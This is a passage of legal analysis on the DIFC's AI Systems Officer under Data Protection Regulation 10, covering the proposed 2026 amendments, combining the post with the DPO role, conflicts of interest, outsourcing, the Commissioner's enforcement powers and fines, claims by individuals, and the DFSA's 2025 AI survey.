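Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, which opened for consultation on 18 June, is the DIFC's first attempt to settle the officer's role in the regulation itself. The press release *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), carried by Mid-East.Info, listed clarifying the role among the consultation's aims, and Gulf News reported that the amendments would "define the role".

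The proposed Regulation 10.3.3 would define the officer's role only in part. According to Hadef & Partners (2026), it keeps the comparison with a DPO but adds regulatory, technical and organisational expertise relevant to governing and certifying a System. The enacted text requires technical skill only by implication, because an officer who does not understand a model can hardly monitor it. Under the proposal, a privacy lawyer who knew the Law well but could not question a vendor's test results would probably not qualify. The law firm's account mentions no required qualification, list of tasks or power to stop a System, but it makes clear that an organisation should not assume its existing DPO has the additional expertise.

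A related change to Regulation 10.3.4 would affect many more firms by requiring even those that do not need an ASO to assign internal responsibility for oversight and compliance. Article 16 of the Law similarly requires firms that do not have to appoint a DPO to be able to tell the Commissioner who is responsible for data protection. The proposal would close a gap for firms that have a DPO but no ASO, such as an insurer that uses a low-risk System to route medical claims. The insurer could presumably name its DPO, but it could no longer let responsibility fall by default to the department that bought the System.

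Evidence suggests that firms need this rule. DFSA's *Artificial Intelligence Survey 2025* (2025) collected answers from 661 financial firms in the DIFC, 88% of those it approached. Dedeoglu reports that it found 21% of firms had no clear accountability or oversight for AI, including some AI that was critical to the business. In January 2026, Waystone's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2026) advised firms to designate either an ASO, where Regulation 10 requires one, or an AI oversight committee. A committee might also satisfy the proposed rule, but the firm should still name a person the Commissioner can call.

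Other proposals would give an officer more to oversee. Hadef & Partners report that safety would be added to the existing design concepts, with safeguards against harm, including physical harm. If a System works through a physical device, users would have to be able to get the required notice through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant. Where no suitable code or certification exists yet for a type of System, the notice would have to describe the privacy measures built into the System. The Commissioner could then ask for an impact assessment or convene a review and audit body, and the ASO would be the obvious person to answer its questions.

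The proposed Regulation 11 would allow the Commissioner to recognise outside accreditation and certification frameworks. A vendor with a recognised foreign certificate might then not need a separate DIFC certification, which would save money for firms that use the same System in several countries. The ASO would have to check that the Commissioner had recognised the scheme, because Regulation 11 would not make foreign certificates valid automatically.

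The consultation closed on 18 July 2026. In August, Noqta still described Regulation 11 as proposed, and no notice of enactment appears to have followed. Firms should check the DIFC's legal database before they appoint someone, because the DIFC can move quickly. The 2023 Regulations took effect before the DIFC had announced them. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation* (2025) lists 8 July as the enactment date of the 2025 amendments to the Law and 15 July as their effective date. A firm that appoints an officer now must meet the 2023 wording, but would be sensible to choose someone who also has the proposed technical expertise.

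## How firms can fill the post, and what happens if they do not

Most firms that need an ASO must also have a DPO, so giving one person both posts is an obvious way to save money. Regulation 10 neither expressly allows nor forbids this. It also has no rules on whether the officer can be a contractor, serve several companies or live abroad. Advisers have answered some of these questions, mostly by inferring from the DPO rules.

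### One person in both posts

The best legal support for a combined post is in Articles 17 and 18 of the Law, which Regulation 10 applies to the ASO. In the text published by DIFC, these Articles let a DPO hold other roles in the firm or its corporate group, as long as they do not create a conflict of interest "or otherwise prevent the proper performance" of the DPO's role. Being the ASO is one such role. Malik tells firms that the same person can hold both posts. The Riffle's *DIFC Data Protection Regulation 10*, a newsletter article based on a briefing by the advisory firm 10 Leaves, agrees, provided the person has the right competencies. Neither cites a rule, but their conclusion is consistent with Articles 17 and 18.

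Having the data protection officer (DPO) hold both posts also has practical advantages. The DPO already reports to senior management, has access to the firm's records and deals with the Commissioner. At a small lender that rents a single model, a separate officer would repeat much of this work.

The main argument against appointing the DPO is that they may lack the competence. Hadef & Partners warned against assuming that the DPO is qualified. That warning concerned the June 2026 proposals, but it also applies to the enacted text, because Article 17 requires the officer to be able to carry out the tasks. A firm can test a DPO's ability with a realistic problem. Suppose the lender's approval rate for applicants under 30 falls by a third after the vendor updates the model. A suitable officer would ask to see how the old and new versions score the same applications, and could judge whether the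 vendor's explanation accounts for the fall. A DPO who could only forward the vendor's reply to the credit team is not ready for the post.

The firm can make up for some gaps in the DPO's expertise with technical help, since Article 17 requires the firm to provide sufficient resources. One day a week of an independent data scientist's time may be enough for a single stable model. This solution would be weaker under the June 2026 proposals, which would probably require the officer to have the expertise personally.

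Workload is also a legal issue, because Article 18 rules out extra duties that prevent the DPO from doing the original job properly. A DPO who already oversees impact assessments, answers requests from individuals and prepares the annual assessment may have no time to test a model after every update. The firm should estimate the hours both jobs will take before it combines the posts, and again when it adds a System.

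The two posts rarely conflict, since both consist of monitoring and advice. The exception is the human approval of the System's purposes. If a firm gives this task to its ASO, the officer will be monitoring his or her own decisions. Someone else in the business should approve the purposes after hearing the officer's advice.

### Which other jobs conflict with the post

Article 18 does not define a conflict of interest. DIFC suggests in its FAQs that firms look to the UK Information Commissioner's Office where the DIFC Commissioner's own guidance has gaps, so they can use the UK office's guidance on DPOs. Under that guidance, a DPO cannot hold a position that leads them to determine the purposes and means of processing personal data. For example, a head of marketing who decides which customers a campaign will target cannot also be the DPO. The DPO also should not have to balance data protection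 against competing business objectives.

The EU Court of Justice used a similar test in *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21) in February 2023. The company's DPO also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The Court held that a conflict may exist if a DPO's other duties would involve determining the objectives and methods of processing. It left national courts to assess each case in light of all the circumstances, including the organisation's structure. The ruling does not bind the DIFC Courts, but it is persuasive because the DIFC rule on conflicts closely resembles the EU provision the Court interpreted.

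A head of data science will usually fail this test. At a lender that builds its own model, this person typically chooses the training data, decides which details about applicants the model uses, and recommends the score below which the lender refuses a loan. Those are decisions about the means of processing. As ASO, he or she would have to tell senior management, and perhaps the Commissioner, if his or her own model was unfair. Technical knowledge does not remove this conflict. A data scientist who checks models but does not build them would be a better choice, provided he or she does not report to the head of data science on ASO work.

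The answer is less clear if the lender rents its model and the head of data science had no part in choosing or configuring it. Even then, the officer could lose their independence when the lender asks the data science team to adjust the model.

A compliance officer is usually a safer choice, because the job is to check other people's decisions. The credit team decides why and how to score applicants, and the compliance officer reviews whether the team follows the rules. But the compliance department may use AI itself, for example to find suspicious payments or monitor staff messages. If the compliance officer chose that System and decides whom it watches, he or she cannot credibly oversee it. The same person could therefore be a suitable ASO for the lender's scoring model but not for its payment monitoring.

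A candidate's seniority can also create a conflict of interest. Bird & Bird's *The rise of Data Protection Officers*, which compares the DIFC and EU rules, notes that management roles may limit which employees can serve as DPO. A chief operating officer, for example, may never work on the model but have a target for how quickly it processes loans. When appointing an officer, a firm should record the candidate's other duties, bonus targets and reporting line, and explain why they do not conflict with the role.

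### Contractors, shared officers and officers abroad

Article 16 of the Law allows a DPO to be an employee, someone who works for another company in the group, or a third party under a service contract. Regulation 10 does not apply Article 16 to the ASO, and neither the Regulation nor the Law has a separate rule on outsourcing the post. Outsourcing is probably lawful, because nothing in Articles 17 and 18 requires the officer to be an employee. A prohibition would also be odd, because the ASO has the same status as a DPO, and outsourcing is a common way to appoint a DPO.

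Providers already sell this service, but one of them, Middle East Privacy, also certifies Systems, as Malik noted. Under Article 51 of the Law, a certification body must demonstrate that its duties create no conflict of interest, and the Commissioner must revoke its accreditation if it no longer meets that condition. The drafters wrote Article 51 for a voluntary scheme that certifies firms' compliance with the Law, but there is no good reason to hold certifiers of high-risk Systems to a lower standard. A firm should therefore use different companies to provide its officer and certify its Systems.

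The service contract should name an individual and a deputy, so a resignation does not leave the post empty. It should also give the officer direct access to senior management and to the firm's records, as Article 17 requires. Penta's *You need a DPO in the DIFC, here’s why*, a page advertising outsourced DPOs, states that a company acting as DPO needs a licence to operate in the UAE. Article 16 contains no such requirement. A firm should ask the provider which licensing rule applies and whether it also covers ASO work.

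The DPO rules are again only an analogy for sharing an ASO between companies. Article 16 lets a group appoint one DPO if that person is easily accessible from each of its companies. No equivalent provision covers the ASO, although Article 17 allows an officer to hold roles across a group. Sharing an ASO is therefore probably acceptable, but each company should make its own appointment, because Regulation 10.3.3 requires the Deployer or Operator to have appointed the officer. A parent company in London that only owns the DIFC lender may be neither.

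An ASO can apparently live abroad, because the residence rule for DPOs does not expressly cover ASOs. The rule still applies to a person who holds both posts, since that person is also a DPO. A firm that appoints a separate ASO abroad should make sure the officer can attend inspections and respond quickly when the model fails.

The officer's location also affects data transfers. The Law defines a "Third Country" as any jurisdiction other than the DIFC, including the rest of the UAE. If an outsourced officer copies applicants' records to an office elsewhere in Dubai, the lender must apply the Law's rules on transferring personal data to a Third Country. The officer can avoid much of the problem by working on the lender's own systems with records that do not identify anyone.

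One officer can probably cover several Systems. Certification applies to each System, but Regulation 10.3.3 requires the firm to have appointed "an" ASO, not a new one for each System. The officer's time and knowledge are again the limit. Someone who understands credit models may know little about a voice assistant that detects signs of distress in callers. The appointment letter should list every System the officer covers, because a general letter from three years earlier is poor evidence that anyone considered the newest System.

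Neither the Law nor Regulation 10 expressly requires a firm to tell the Commissioner that it has appointed an ASO. The Commissioner can still find out, because Article 52 allows him to demand specified information by written notice. According to DIFC, the notification that firms update each year also covers accountability measures, so a firm could mention its officer there. The DIFC's 2024 entry for a Global Privacy Assembly award referred to separate guidance and FAQs on Regulation 10. Firms should check the current versions for any filing step before assuming they have nothing to file.

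### What the Commissioner can do

A firm that fails to appoint a mandatory DPO breaches the Law, but the breach does not in itself prohibit its processing. A missing ASO is more serious because Regulation 10.3.3 then prohibits the use of the System, even if the lender's model is certified and treats applicants fairly.

A DPO who discovers that the ASO post is empty may have to report it to the Commissioner under Article 17. The lender should have human staff handle the applications until it has an ASO. It could appoint its DPO as interim ASO if that person can do the work, but appointing someone in name only would expose the lender to the argument that its ASO lacks the required competencies.

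Under Article 59, the Commissioner can direct a firm to take a particular step or stop processing data for a particular purpose. He could give the lender two weeks to appoint an officer, or order it to stop using the model immediately. In the direction, he must identify the breach and tell the firm that it can seek judicial review. The firm also has 14 days to ask him to reconsider. If it ignores the direction, he can ask the court for an order against the firm or one of its officers. He can also issue a public reprimand.

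For a lender that no longer has enough staff to assess loans by hand, an order to stop could cost more than a fine.

Schedule 2 of the Law lists maximum fines for particular breaches, but the March 2022 version has no entry for Regulation 10 or the ASO. Hadef & Partners list three changes to the schedule in July 2025, none of which concerns the ASO. The table shows how the most relevant fines would apply.

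| Breach | Maximum fine | Whether it fits a missing ASO |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appoint a required DPO (Article 16) | $50,000 | Only if the firm also lacks a required DPO |
| Failure to assess the impact of high-risk processing (Article 20) | $50,000, raised from $20,000 in July 2025 | Only if the firm also skipped the assessment |
| Failure to comply with a direction (Article 59) | $75,000 | Only after the Commissioner has issued a direction and the firm has ignored it |
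| Any contravention of the Law (general fine under Article 62) | No fixed limit | Yes |

The Commissioner could not simply apply the $50,000 fine for having no DPO to a firm with no ASO, though it looks like the natural equivalent. That fine is for breaching Article 16, and the duty to appoint an ASO comes from Regulation 10.3.3.

The relevant penalty is the general fine, which Article 62 allows the Commissioner to impose for a contravention of the Law, including the Regulations. The amount must be appropriate and proportionate, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the risk of actual harm to individuals. A lender whose officer left a week ago should therefore expect a much smaller fine than one that has scored thousands of people without ever appointing an officer. There is no published figure from which either firm could calculate its exposure.

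Paying a fine on time ends proceedings for that contravention, but the Commissioner may still act if the contravention continues. Payment does not make the use lawful, so the lender would still have to appoint an officer or stop using the model.

### Claims by individuals

Since July 2025, people affected by a System have been able to go directly to court if a breach causes them damage, including distress. Previously, as DLA Piper explain, they could seek compensation in court only after complaining to the Commissioner, and only if he declined to act or took action they disagreed with.

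A refused borrower would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage. The lender could argue that the missing officer had no effect on the decision, because the applicant had missed six payments and any lender would have refused the loan. The borrower could reply that without an officer the lender had no right to use the model, so the refusal came from an unlawful use. The enacted text does not settle whether a court should ask what would have happened with an officer in post or without the model. The claim would be stronger if the model had made a mistake that a competent officer would probably have found, such as treating two people with the same name as one.

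The vendor may also be liable. Article 64 makes a controller liable for damage from processing that infringes the Law. A processor is liable only if it breached duties aimed specifically at processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor could argue that Regulation 10.3.3 binds everyone, not processors specifically. But the provision names the Operator as one of the two parties that can appoint the officer, and Regulation 10 treats an Operator as a processor. If both firms are responsible, each is liable for all the damage, so the borrower can recover the full amount from either firm.

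Someone who does not want to sue can complain to the Commissioner, and several people affected by the same breach can complain together. The Commissioner can also ask the court to award compensation to a person who has suffered material damage and would find it hard to bring a claim.

### Published enforcement

The Commissioner's published record contains many routine fines and few investigations. For 2024, DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* lists 331 inspections, 64 decision notices for administrative fines and three investigations, all still pending. It attributes the fines to basic failures, such as not renewing a notification or not completing the annual assessment. It lists only four decision notices from investigations between 2022 and 2025.

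None of these entries refers to Regulation 10. The list dates from November 2025, before the reported start of enforcement in January 2026, so it does not show how the Commissioner has treated missing officers since then. It does suggest that he is used to finding simple omissions through large-scale checks. If firms had to name their ASO in a questionnaire, he could find a missing one just as easily.

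### The 2025 survey of AI oversight

There is no public figure for how many firms need an ASO and lack one. The closest evidence is the DFSA's June 2025 AI survey (DFSA, 2025), which covered only DFSA-authorised firms and left out the DIFC's other businesses, such as recruitment agencies and shops. AI adoption among respondents rose from 33% (177 firms) to 52% (345 firms).

The 21% of firms without clear accountability for AI must be a share of the 345 firms using AI, because the 72 firms it represents are only 11% of all respondents. The DFSA also reports that almost 90% of firms had made someone responsible for overseeing AI, which is hard to reconcile with a chart showing that the same 72 firms had made nobody responsible. The 21% is therefore best treated as approximate, though even half that share would be a notable gap among regulated financial firms.

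The figure measures AI governance, not compliance with Regulation 10.3.3. A firm whose only AI tool summarises meetings may have nobody in charge of it and still not need an ASO. A lender could count as having clear accountability because its head of data science is responsible for the scoring model. That person would be a poor choice for ASO, and the lender may never have appointed one. Many firms had named someone such as a chief AI officer or head of compliance, and some of these people could become the ASO if they pass the tests for competence and conflicts.

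Firms' answers suggest that uncertainty about the rules is part of the problem. The most common obstacle to governing AI was a lack of regulatory guidance, cited by 255 firms, while 241 cited a lack of knowledge and expertise. According to Penta's *AI adoption in the DIFC is running ahead of accountability*, the DFSA sent a new survey on 30 July 2026, with replies due by 27 August. The survey again covers governance and oversight, so its results could show whether fewer firms now have no one in charge of AI.
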